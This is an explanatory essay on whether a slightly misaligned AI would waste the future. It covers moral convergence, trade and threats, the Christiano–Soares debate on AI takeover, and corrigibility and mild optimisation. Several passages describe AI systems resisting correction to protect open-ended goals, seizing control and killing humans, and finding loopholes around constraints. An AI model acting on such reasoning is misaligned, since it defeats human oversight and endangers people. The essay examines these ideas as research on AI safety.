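Optimists can point out that nearly everyone favours health, wealth and freedom, and that many moral disputes come from disagreements about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But people can value health, wealth and freedom without agreeing on what they are for. Hedonists and their critics, for example, both value health and money, but for different ends.

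Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the US government pressed it hard to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. This kind of agreement depends on who has power and what people gain by fitting in, and both could change.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot and have gone only ten metres. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but almost three kilometres apart after 100 miles. Future people may also be able to redesign their own minds, which would let them diverge much faster.

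### Whether moral progress will continue

Over the last few centuries, much of the world has turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women. If people's values improved because they became wiser and better educated, their values might keep improving until they reach the moral truth.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that we can infer this from history. People whose values were shaped by recent history will naturally think that values have improved. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the major wars. Or they may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case the trend could end once AI does the work. A change that looks like progress can also be a decline by another standard. If the US fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have over a billion people, and a total utilitarian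 could regard the absence of those additional people as an enormous loss.

Their most convincing argument applies even if the moral progress was real. Much of it happened because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't do any of this. Designers could make digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who never exist can't object to that. This method therefore fails for several of the questions that matter most on a fussy theory.

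### What advice and abundance could change

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning. Each person might be able to run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each equivalent to millions of years of thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bostrom's suggestion that the best human philosophers are like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If most moral disagreement comes from limited ability, better reasoning might largely resolve it.

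But people would have to want advice about their values, not only about how to pursue them. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their worldview. Few people would skip buying their partner a birthday present because they suspected that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would spend the money on strangers. In a 2026 interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that the most likely failure is a lack of motivation. People often accept the arguments for vegetarianism or for giving to charity and then do nothing.

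Wealth might make people more willing to spend on doing good, because their selfish wants become less urgent as they get richer, while there is always more good to do. Someone with even a weak wish to do good might therefore spend almost everything on it once they had millions of times today's wealth. But some selfish wants have no natural limit. A person might want a bigger art installation than a rival's, or might want to collect galaxies like stamps, a comparison MacAskill makes in Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*

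Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires together hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings. This is weak evidence about how vastly richer people would behave, but it suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people generous.

Altruists might also gain influence by being patient. If they start with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows 2% a year relative to everyone else's, they will own more than half after about 230 years. However, the most important decisions may come sooner. People can also be very patient in pursuit of selfish or mistaken goals.

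### Why reflection may not bring agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument against general agreement has one branch for moral realism and one for antirealism.

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts for everyone to discover, and careful thinkers might end up with the same beliefs. But those facts may seem very strange and conflict with what people want. Externalists hold that a person can believe an act is wrong without feeling any less inclined to do it. If they are right, everyone could discover the moral truth and carry on as before. Internalists hold that moral beliefs always bring some motivation. If they are right, people might avoid learning a truth that would make them give up things they enjoy, much as some avoid lectures about their duty to give to charity.

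If antirealism is true, this gap between truth and motivation mostly disappears, because what is best for each person to aim at depends on what they would want on reflection. But then no shared truth makes different people's conclusions match. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences were best and which physical structures produced them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare relying on shared human preferences for that agreement to expecting two people to pick the same needle from an astronomical haystack.

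People would also have to decide how to reflect. One person might trust their intuitions about particular cases, while another might give them up for the sake of a simple theory. They might differ, too, in how far they are willing to move from their starting values. Antirealism gives no reason to think that one of these procedures is correct for everybody.

The antirealist branch is persuasive only for people whose reflective values are fussy. Someone who would be satisfied with any rich, free and kind society doesn't need others to agree with them about the best possible experience. The realist branch shows that moral knowledge might not motivate people, but it gives little idea of how often that would happen. MacAskill himself is very uncertain. He told 80,000 Hours that anything seemed possible to him, from large numbers of people converging to all eight billion ending up with different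 views.

### Whether a slightly wrong AI would correct itself

Many people expect humans to agree with one another on reflection but don't expect AIs to agree with humans. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this combination less plausible than either very little agreement or agreement among minds of many kinds. If the target is narrow, common human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something else would have to, such as overwhelming arguments or the nature of good experiences, and it would probably influence AIs too.

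If this argument is right, an AI with slightly wrong values might correct itself, but probably only in a world where AIs with very wrong values would too. The argument is weaker if the target is wider. Common human preferences might then be enough for humans to agree, and an AI that had learned most of those preferences would be more likely than an alien to agree with them.

Reflection can correct mistaken beliefs more easily than mistaken goals. Suppose an AI wants people and digital minds to be happy, and it copies a program because it wrongly believes the program feels joy. Once it understands consciousness better, it will stop, because the copies don't serve its goal. If the AI instead values the outward signs of joy, whether or not anyone feels it, learning that the program feels nothing gives it no reason to stop. This is Yudkowsky's point that a mind judges changes to its goals by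 the goals it already has.

Designers could try to avoid this problem by giving the AI the goal of doing whatever is best, along with a provisional idea of what that is. If realism is true, and the AI understands "best" in the right way, it could discover and correct mistakes in the provisional idea. If antirealism is true, the designers would also have to specify whose reflection the AI should follow and how that reflection should work. A small mistake there could affect every later conclusion.

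An AI that would eventually correct its goals might still act on them too soon. If it settles the galaxies for the wrong purpose, discovering the right one later may not help.

### Whether anyone needs to aim at the best

People grew richer over the last few centuries mostly by pursuing wealth for themselves and their families, because trade made both sides richer. The future might similarly become mostly great without anyone trying to make it so. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is plausible if wellbeing is all that matters and people who have the best experiences can directly recognise how good those experiences are. But the best experiences might require a mind so different from a human one that nobody would seek them for their own sake.

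Self-interest also gives people little reason to create happy lives that don't benefit them, and it might lead them to create miserable servants that do. If things such as knowledge are valuable in themselves, their usefulness for many goals isn't enough either, because people who want them only as tools will probably produce much less of them than they could. For example, someone who reads for practical reasons will end up with far fewer books than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

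### How a trade can satisfy both sides

People can trade for moral reasons as well as selfish ones. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about littering. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

Trade on a cosmic scale could be much more valuable. Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia achieves nearly all possible value, while a small group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians could fill the other accessible galaxies with as much happiness as possible.

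Suppose the utilitarians start with 1% of the 20 billion accessible galaxies. Without a trade, their future is worth about 0.01 by their standards. If they trade for every galaxy except the Milky Way, it is worth 0.99999999995. The majority have little use for the other galaxies, so they lose almost nothing by their own standards and might agree in return for something modest, such as a guarantee that nobody will ever disturb the Milky Way.

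Groups could also trade because they care about different times or places, or because some are more willing to take risks. Sometimes the same resources could satisfy more than one group. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Superintelligent AI might also make trades easier by finding deals nobody had thought of and enforcing contracts between people who don't trust each other.

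Reflection and trade can't help if the people who hold the right values have no power. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that at least one person in a million holds them. If ten people chosen at random ruled the world, there would be about a 1 in 100,000 chance that any of them held those values. If ten million people shared power, the chance would be over 99.99%. A single near-aligned sovereign would be the extreme case, because nobody else would have anything it needed in trade.

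Even a society that shares power widely might forbid the trades that matter most. A majority might ban the experiences that a minority considers best, and MacAskill thinks the bans on MDMA and psychedelic drugs may already do this by a hedonist's standards. Deals may also be harder to reach later. People who bargain while they are fairly poor might give up distant galaxies in exchange for comfort and safety, but once they are very rich, they may have only unlimited wants left, which are much harder to satisfy.

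### Why linear views gain little from trade

Trade is much less useful when both sides hold linear views, because each always has a use for more resources. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill imagined two kinds of utilitarian who disagree about which lives are happiest. If each thinks the other's favourite life is worthless, a trade can help only if both consider some hybrid life more than half as good as their own favourite. Otherwise, both do at least as well by dividing the resources and each creating the lives they prefer.

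A small group gains little even when a good hybrid exists. Suppose it controls 1% of the resources and the other group will accept any deal that leaves it no worse off. The most the small group can achieve depends on how good the hybrid is.

| Value of the hybrid by both standards | Most that the 1% group can achieve |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.015 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

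If the hybrid is worth 0.9, the other group loses a tenth of the value of any resources it switches to the hybrid. The 1% that the small group gave up therefore makes up for switching at most a tenth of all the resources. The small group gets almost everything only if the hybrid is nearly perfect for both sides, and MacAskill suspects that such hybrids are rare.

People with similar values may therefore gain less from trading with each other than people with very different values. In another of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, two people who worship different gods can't worship both at once, but either of them could easily make a deal with an environmentalist. Likewise, it might be easier to share the universe with an AI that wants something strange but limited than with one that wants unlimited amounts of a slightly wrong kind of happiness.

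So it matters how many people with linear preferences hold the right ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 has altruistic preferences, altruists will make up about one in 100 of those with linear preferences. Altruists today are more likely than others to care about the whole universe, but wealth and reflection may give many other people linear preferences too. If all the altruists agreed on the right values and trade with other linear groups failed, the future would be worth roughly 0.01.

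MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor have explored a way that people with linear preferences might still cooperate. Suppose that a million people each want as many copies of themselves as possible but also care slightly about some shared good. Acting alone, each would spend everything on copies. But if they all agreed to split the cost of the shared good equally, each person would give up one dollar's worth of copies for every million dollars spent on it. The deal is worthwhile for anyone who values a dollar spent on the shared good more than a millionth as much as a dollar spent on copies.

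But each person would do better still by letting the others contribute. People might even change their own preferences so that they no longer cared about the shared good and had no reason to contribute. A government could force everyone to contribute, but possibly to the wrong thing. MacAskill worries that people would choose something like knowledge or survival, which almost every society finds useful even if it has little value in itself.

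### An AI that cares a little about human values

An AI could also be near-aligned in the sense that it gives the right values a little weight among others. It might therefore leave people a small part of the universe. The table shows how much different shares are worth if people use them as well as possible and the AI fills the rest with lifeless junk. The last column uses the same curve as before, on which a common-sense utopia around one star is worth 0.8 and the ceiling applies to what humanity adds.

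| Share left for people | Number of stars | Value on a linear view | Value with a low ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 1 | 10⁻²² | At least 0.8 |
| One trillionth of all resources | 10 billion | 10⁻¹² | Almost 1 |
| One galaxy in 20 billion | 500 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Almost 1 |
| One hundredth of all resources | 10²⁰ | 0.01 | Almost 1 |

A future in which people keep one galaxy is near-best if value has a low ceiling, but if value grows linearly with resources, that future is worth only about one 20-millionth of the 0.001 threshold that MacAskill and Trammell use for an existential catastrophe.

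An AI doesn't need to care much about people to leave them this much. Suppose it mainly wants paperclips and gives human flourishing a billionth of the weight, but values that flourishing on the curve with the low ceiling. The first few stars full of happy people would matter much more to it than the paperclips it could make there. It would get the most of what it wanted by leaving people about 19 stars, enough for a future worth almost 1 on that curve. If its concern for people were linear, it would prefer to make more paperclips and would leave them nothing.

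### Christiano and Soares on slight kindness

Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated whether a misaligned AI would care about people even this much. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argued that an AI indifferent to people would kill them, because it could use the energy in living things and in the Sun and would have reason to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence. He granted that an AI that cared about people would spare them. But he thought getting an AI to still care even slightly after it had reflected and become extremely capable was "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

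Christiano replied that Soares should compare what an AI would lose by sparing humans with how much it might care about them. He estimated that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. Keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than these gains. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and humans spend much more than that on all sorts of things they care about only slightly.

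He still thought an AI takeover had something like a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He thought the main danger was that AIs would be fighting each other or would not yet be powerful enough to take over safely. An AI at war might destroy the Earth's environment to gain a few days on a rival, even if speed made almost no difference to how much of the universe AIs could eventually reach.

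In another discussion that year, Christiano argued that humans are our only example of intelligent minds and that they care at least a little about weaker creatures. He thought minds with messy, varied preferences would have many chances to develop some such concern. Yudkowsky had listed several accidents of human evolution and culture that might explain kindness, but Christiano thought a long list made kindness look less unusual, since other minds would have their own accidents.

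Soares's best objection was that caring about people in some way is much easier than caring about them in the right way. An AI might grant everyone's wishes before they were wise enough to use them well. It might prefer to replace people with improved versions, just as humans who wanted to help a less developed alien species might be tempted to teach it their own values. It might not spend even a trillionth of its resources on people if it could use that trillionth for something similar that it liked slightly better.

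Christiano answered that most kind people would ask the creatures they were trying to help, and try something else if the creatures hated it. Respecting what someone says they want doesn't require a complete theory of their deepest values. Soares worried that people might agree to each small change and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen. But he moved somewhat towards the view that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and distort their lives.

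Oliver Habryka, who joined the discussion, doubted that kindness towards existing people would survive reflection. An AI might decide that the people alive when it took control were not special, and care instead about other possible minds that it found more appealing. If so, reflection would be dangerous when an AI started out kind.

Today's AI systems learn from a lot of human writing, and developers train them to be helpful, so they are more likely than a random mind to have some concern for people. But competition between AIs might remove any preference that wastes resources, and small preferences can lose to larger ones. Humans, for example, spend money on animal welfare, but they spend far more on meat, eggs and milk from animals that often suffer.

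Christiano is more persuasive on whether AIs would care at all, since Soares never explained why slight concern should be so rare, but Soares is more persuasive on whether they would care about the right thing. Even on a theory that sets a low upper limit on how good a future can be, an AI that preserved something merely resembling humanity might achieve very little of value.

Their disagreement matters much less on a linear view, because a trillionth of the universe is worth a trillionth of the best future whether or not people survive to enjoy it. Soares said that the details of survival mattered little to him compared with making the whole universe wonderful. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter replied that most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls the galaxies. Soares suspected that they would change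 their minds on reflection. The same disagreement about value divides fussy and easygoing theorists.

### How threats could destroy the gains from trade

Groups that can make deals can also threaten each other. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to torture many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her.

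Those with the right values may be particularly vulnerable to extortion because they care about what happens to others and may refuse to make threats themselves. Paying for moral improvements can also invite extortion. If a group pays farmers to close cruel farms, someone could plan an even crueller farm to be paid not to open it. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this kind of extortion was his biggest worry about relying on trade between many groups.

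Even if nobody ever carries out a threat, the right side can still lose most of its resources. Carrying out threats is worse because it deliberately produces what other people most want to avoid. Suppose people use 99% of the universe's resources well and 1% to carry out threats, and that value is linear in resources. If a unit of resources can do as much harm as good, the future is worth 0.98. If it can do a hundred times as much harm as good, the future is worth −0.01, slightly worse than extinction.

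If there is a low ceiling on the value humanity can add, the result depends on how goods and bads combine. Under joint aggregation, the same 1% would be almost harmless if each bad unit outweighed 90 good ones, because a great deal of good would remain after subtracting the bad. If each outweighed 100, the future would be worse than extinction. Under separate aggregation, even one part in 10²² could remove most of the value.

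Moorhouse and MacAskill assess the chance of reaching a mostly-great future through trade, assuming that threats use up a small but significant share of resources.

| Correct theory of value | Some groups carry out threats | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Low ceiling, joint aggregation, bads count about as much as goods | Likely | Likely |
| Low ceiling, joint aggregation, bads count much more | Unlikely | Likely |
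| Low ceiling, separate aggregation | Unlikely; at best worth about 0 | Likely |
| Linear, bads count about as much as goods | Uncertain; unlikely without good hybrids | Unlikely without good hybrids |
| Linear, bads count much more | Unlikely | Unlikely without good hybrids |

A ceiling that makes a small share of the universe enough for a great future can therefore make threats more dangerous. Preventing threats would help on most of these theories, even if it took a lot of resources. But Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats in depth, and that people publish little about them because learning about threats can make someone more likely to use them. They also doubt that every group would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

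### How much value to expect

In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to about 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after more detailed analysis.

The estimates are personal judgements rather than calculations from a model. They are also averages, so they don't describe the most likely future. If there were a 10% chance of a future worth 75% of the best possible one, and every other future were worth nothing, the expected value would be 7.5%. The average would also be about 7.5% if every future were worth about that much, but then steady improvement would matter more than the chance of a great success.

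In Forethought's summary of the arguments, MacAskill wrote that trade and partial agreement make the expected value "comfortably above 1%", with the big caveat that this holds only if we set aside the risk of futures with enormous suffering. If suffering counts much more than happiness, a small chance of such a future could outweigh everything that trade might achieve.

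## The case that a near-aligned AI need not decide the future

A near-aligned AI's slightly wrong goals can ruin the future only if they decide what happens. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith argues that such goals need not decide it, even if value is fragile, because an AI with strange values could still follow instructions safely. He wrote the paper shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic.

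His main opponents are Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that current methods will produce superintelligences that want, and will get, a world humans would find worthless.

### Refusing to lie and reducing the number of lies

Carlsmith would like AIs to treat instructions the way some people treat lying. Such a person simply refuses to lie, even if refusing now will lead them to tell five lies later. Someone who instead wanted the world to contain as few lies as possible might tell a lie today to prevent five tomorrow and, with enough power, reorganise society to stop people lying. The AI Carlsmith has in mind would reject any action that broke its instructions, without trying to maximise how often it obeys over time. It would therefore have no reason to prevent a shutdown just because it can't follow instructions once it is off.

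He thinks motives of this kind can keep an AI safe despite small errors in instilling them. Suppose designers want an honest AI but get one that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every case that came up in training but differs in some others. The AI will still be safe if the two concepts agree in the situations it actually meets. Human concepts of honesty differ in similar ways. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some bizarre hypothetical statement is a lie, but that gives someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation only a weak reason to distrust Bob there.

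The error does more damage when an AI uses the concept as a target than as a filter. A roughly correct idea of cats is enough to recognise one in an unfamiliar photograph, but creating the most catlike image possible pushes that idea to its extreme, where small errors matter most. Honest people usually treat honesty as a filter. They discard the dishonest options and choose among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

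Even an AI that looked for the most "schmonest" action would have no obvious reason to reshape the universe, though it might do something odd. An AI with a slightly wrong idea of happiness would have a reason, because every additional galaxy could hold more of what it mistakes for happiness.

A filter is much less reliable when the AI also has an ambitious goal that the filter obstructs. Harmful actions that get through may be rare, but an AI that searches hard enough for the best way to reach its goal will find some, just as an AI that searches enough futures will find ones it overrates. If harmful shortcuts work best, it will probably choose one. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. For example, an AI told to make people happier, but forbidden to alter their brains without consent, might talk nearly everyone into consenting.

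Carlsmith accepts that people will want AIs to pursue difficult long-term outcomes. He hopes AIs can do so out of obedience itself, just as a virtuous person might work tirelessly to save children because virtue requires it. If such an AI's idea of obedience broke down in a strange situation, its effort on the task might break down too, leaving it useless rather than dangerous. This is plausible if its whole idea of obedience becomes vague, but the argument is less reassuring if the AI keeps the goal and loses only the limits, for example by remembering to make money but forgetting what counts as fraud.

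Making the limits absolute doesn't solve this. An AI that accepted no risk of breaking a rule might be too cautious to be useful, while one that gave the rule too little weight would break it whenever the stakes were high enough.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs will stay correctable

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction, which they call "corrigible", is a better near-term aim than a sovereign. But they expect attempts to build a corrigible AI with current methods to fail.

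Yudkowsky and Soares note that developers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its motives directly. This could leave it with a tangle of alien drives that merely happen to produce good behaviour in training. They compare this to natural selection, which favoured humans who left many descendants but gave them desires for sex and rich food. People's use of contraception and taste for ice cream later showed that they had never wanted descendants above all else. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, simply because it would be more intelligent and have more options.

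They also argue that if an AI has many complicated preferences, "at least one is likely to be open-ended", meaning the AI could always get a little more of what it wants by using more matter and energy. Almost any such preference gives it a reason to resist correction, because letting people change its goals would stop it from getting what it wants now. Developers would therefore need an AI that wants something different from what humans want but still leaves the galaxies to them.

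Their pessimism rests partly on experience. Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard, and Important*, describes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's concerted attempt to specify a corrigible mind, which included help from talented outsiders and conversations with people who thought it would be easy in a toy setting. Carlsmith thinks such work focused too narrowly on agents that maximise one unchanging measure of how good the outcome is. Such an agent will naturally protect that measure from change. A person who refuses to lie at each moment is different, because their main concern changes from not lying now to not lying at the next moment.

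Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents won't have changeable aims, because these can lead to pointless losses, such as paying for a series of trades that leaves them where they started. Carlsmith replies that such losses may be too small to matter. Charm and energy seem to contribute far more to success than perfect consistency.

Yudkowsky thinks these problems also make a near-aligned sovereign unlikely. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he explains that the book barely discusses the fragility of value because current technology is too crude to produce a "close miss", such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not freedom. He expects an AI whose goals look partly right in training but are best satisfied by outcomes completely different from what we want. If he is right, it matters little in practice how much value a slightly misaligned superintelligence would achieve, because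 we are unlikely to get one.

Carlsmith's strongest reply is that an AI with strange motives will behave strangely in some situations, but not necessarily in the ones that matter or in a catastrophic way. Pessimists argue that slightly wrong goals lead to worthless futures, but they would also need to show that slightly wrong decision rules, which produced the same behaviour as the right ones in testing, would probably lead to disaster afterwards. He hasn't seen a good argument for this. He adds that people who count present AIs' bad behaviour as evidence should also count their good behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Developers might also be able to make an AI more capable while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, and then test it thoroughly before giving it one.

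These replies weaken the case that the method is sure to fail, but they don't show that it would work. Obedience could be fragile even if no one has a good argument that it is, and the good behaviour of chatbots in 2025 is weak evidence about a system able to reshape the world. Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, which could help people learn how to align stronger ones.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, largely agrees with the book, but he told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that he would make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He considers this strategy high-risk and said that essentially nobody had tested it in experiments.

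### Optimising less hard

An AI could also have goals for the world but pursue them less intensely, which researchers call mild or soft optimisation. One proposed design, the quantiliser, rates many possible plans and then picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 1%. Suppose an AI considers a trillion futures and greatly overrates one in a million of them, as in the earlier Goodhart example. If it chose the highest-rated future, it would almost certainly choose an overrated one. A quantiliser would choose at random from the top ten billion, of which only about a million are overrated, so it would have about a 0.01% chance of choosing an overrated one.

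This works only if most of the futures the AI considers are reasonable. If they are random arrangements of matter, most of the top 1% will be bad.

Mild optimisation also loses value when the AI's ratings are right, and it loses more under more demanding theories of value. In the model where value is the product of five random factors, a random choice from the best 1% of futures achieves on average about 57% of the value of a best feasible future. With twenty factors, the average is about 11%.

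Carlsmith finds it puzzling that anyone might prefer a less optimised future, since, leaving moral uncertainty aside, "less optimised" seems to mean "worse". But a future can be less optimised by one standard and better by another. Optimising only mildly could prevent a disaster if an AI's values were slightly wrong, though it would only waste value if they were exactly right. Mild optimisation is therefore a kind of insurance, which people could also use if they doubted their own values.

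### Leaving the decision to people

The people who instruct an obedient AI may have slightly wrong values too, and they may fail to correct their errors through reflection or trade. They could even recreate the problem of the sovereign by telling an obedient superintelligence to fill the universe with whatever is best. Carlsmith suspects that an AI would need a much more accurate idea of goodness to carry out that order than to remain correctable.

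Human control may not look very promising on a fussy theory. The moral philosopher MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had "no clue" what a good society after the arrival of advanced AI would look like. He estimates that a surviving humanity would achieve between 5% and 10% of the possible value. On a linear view, a near-aligned sovereign might achieve 30% if its favourite use of resources was 30% as good as the best one. If the human future is worth 7.5%, the midpoint of MacAskill's range, it is only as good as a one in four chance of that sovereign and a three in four chance of a worthless future.

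This comparison relies on guesses, and it leaves out the main advantage of an obedient AI, which is that people can change their minds, as they can't once a sovereign takes over. Carlsmith also doubts that rule by even a perfectly benevolent AI would be ideal. He would rather see people use obedient AIs to become wiser, partly so they can decide which AIs, if any, should have more independence. Some reply that another group will eventually build a sovereign with its own values unless a benevolent sovereign rules or someone enforces limits on AI development. Carlsmith thinks they haven't adequately defended this claim.

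### How early choices could last

People can use that advantage only while they can still change course. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that they may soon lose much of this ability, even if no AI takes it from them. Rulers have always eventually lost control because they die, can't determine their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably do what they would have wanted. Advanced AI could remove all these limits.

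He imagines that one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It could train an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, then store copies in many places. Whenever later versions learned something new, the government could reload the original to check that their goals hadn't changed. It would be as if American judges could consult the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that such institutions could probably pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

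The government in this example has solved the problem that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, because its AIs do exactly what it wants. But AIs that are better at following instructions can also preserve a mistake in the constitution more reliably.

Early choices could also last without a constitution. Leaders might live indefinitely. Most new minds would probably be AIs, and their designers could choose their preferences. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on citizens designed to approve of the regime. Even a free society might give every new mind the society's current moral beliefs, losing the fresh views that new generations bring. People might also alter their own brains, for example to make their religious faith unshakeable, perhaps because their neighbours expect it.

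A government could extend its power in steps instead of securing it forever at once. If it was sure of ruling for ten years, it could use that time to secure another twenty, then forty, doubling each time. Ten such steps would cover more than 10,000 years. If each had a 99% chance of success, the government would have about a 90% chance of completing them all. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

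If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first can keep them, so the first division of resources in space could be permanent. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. People might therefore have to decide who owns the stars soon after they develop advanced AI.

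He expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third, and he attributes most of this to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. Two-thirds of the uncertainty would remain, but that is compatible with a high chance that this century rules out a good future. Suppose the future has a 10% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The variance would fall by exactly a third on average if this century had a one in four chance of raising that 10% to 40% and a three in four chance of reducing it to zero.

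MacAskill's argument is more convincing about what rulers could try than about whether they would succeed for millions of years. He assumes that scientific discovery will eventually slow down and that superintelligent planning will prevent most mistakes. Carlsmith finds it unclear whether mature technology would give anyone that much control.

### Whether good values can keep their share

Even if every AI obeys its users, some users' values may make them better at gaining resources. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, Carlsmith examines what Paul Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, a utilitarian competing with a paperclip maximiser can copy everything it does to gain resources, then use those resources to create happiness instead of paperclips. If the assumption is true, good values have no built-in disadvantage, and people who hold them can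 hope to keep roughly their original share of the universe.

Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust-like" agent that only wants to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The utilitarian can't copy this strategy without destroying the resources it hoped to use. If both set out from the same place at the same time, the faster one reaches every galaxy first, however small its speed advantage.

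The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser would both benefit from agreeing not to waste galaxies in a race, but trade doesn't help with the locust-like agent, which wants to burn them. Good agents may also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, spend time reflecting on their values, or have fragile humans to protect.

It is unclear how much value this would destroy. Everyone's spacecraft might travel close to the maximum possible speed, in which case burning more fuel would gain almost nothing. A commenter on the talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, and so expected unrestrained locust-like agents to destroy about 20% of the future's value. But being able to defend a galaxy helps only those who reach it in time.

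The same commenter described two other dangers that might destroy about as much value. A race to launch spacecraft could leave behind people who stop to think, and a small group might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that could destroy everything. If each of the three dangers independently had a 20% chance of destroying all value, only about half would remain in expectation.

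A universe of locust-like agents might also have some value. They would have to be clever enough to build spaceships, and Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether every sufficiently intelligent, self-aware mind is conscious. He suggests such a future might be like nature today, which some people find wonderful and others find horrible. But he thinks it could easily be so bad that people shouldn't risk it.

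### What later generations could repair

A long-lived civilisation can recover from long mistakes. Suppose it could flourish for ten billion years but wastes the first ten million because it wrongly believes that some worthless activity is valuable. If its resources remain intact and it could have produced the same value every year, it loses only 0.1% of the total on a linear view. Obedient AIs would be very useful here, since they would stop the activity as soon as people asked them to.

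But if the civilisation has burned a fifth of its galaxies, it can never achieve more than 80% of the possible value on the same view. Past suffering can't be undone either, and under separate aggregation even a small amount of it could keep the future from being mostly great. And if people have designed every new mind to approve of the mistake, the civilisation may still have the power to correct it but have nobody who wants to.

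In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists ways to keep options open, including preventing autocracy, slowing the growth of AI capabilities, governing space and making commitments explicitly temporary. People could revise a temporary agreement on how to divide up the stars, for example, if they found a better way to use them.

It would be a poor way to keep out locust-like agents, which might need only one lapse to start burning galaxies. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits on this kind of competition, but he worries that the necessary control could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Because one lapse might be enough, people might have to make these limits permanent to keep other choices open, and they would then have little chance to correct mistakes in them.

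## When optimising a nearly right objective destroys what it leaves out

Disagreement over whether a nearly aligned superintelligence would waste the future starts with a fairly technical question: does a small error in an AI's objective cause a small loss or a large one? Mathematics and experiments can help answer it. The answer depends on the kind of error and on how the good things in life combine.

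### Five goods and one omission

Suppose an AI divides a budget of 1 among health, friendship, knowledge, freedom and beauty. All five matter equally, so the best division gives each 0.2. But the AI's objective leaves out beauty, so the AI gives 0.25 to each of the other four and nothing to beauty.

If true value is the sum of the square roots of the five amounts, the best division is worth 5 × √0.2, or about 2.24, and the AI's division is worth 4 × √0.25, or 2, which is 89% of the best. If true value is the product of the five amounts, the AI's division is worth 0, because one of the amounts is 0. If true value is the total amount of good things, the AI's division loses nothing, because extra health fully makes up for the missing beauty.

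Suppose the AI includes beauty but underweights it, allocating 0.24 to each of the other four goods and 0.04 to beauty. The product is then 0.24⁴ × 0.04, or 41% of its maximum, while the sum of square roots is 97% of its maximum. The table shows how both results change with the amount allocated to beauty, if the AI divides the rest equally.

| Spent on the fifth good | Sum of square roots | Product | Geometric mean |
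|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

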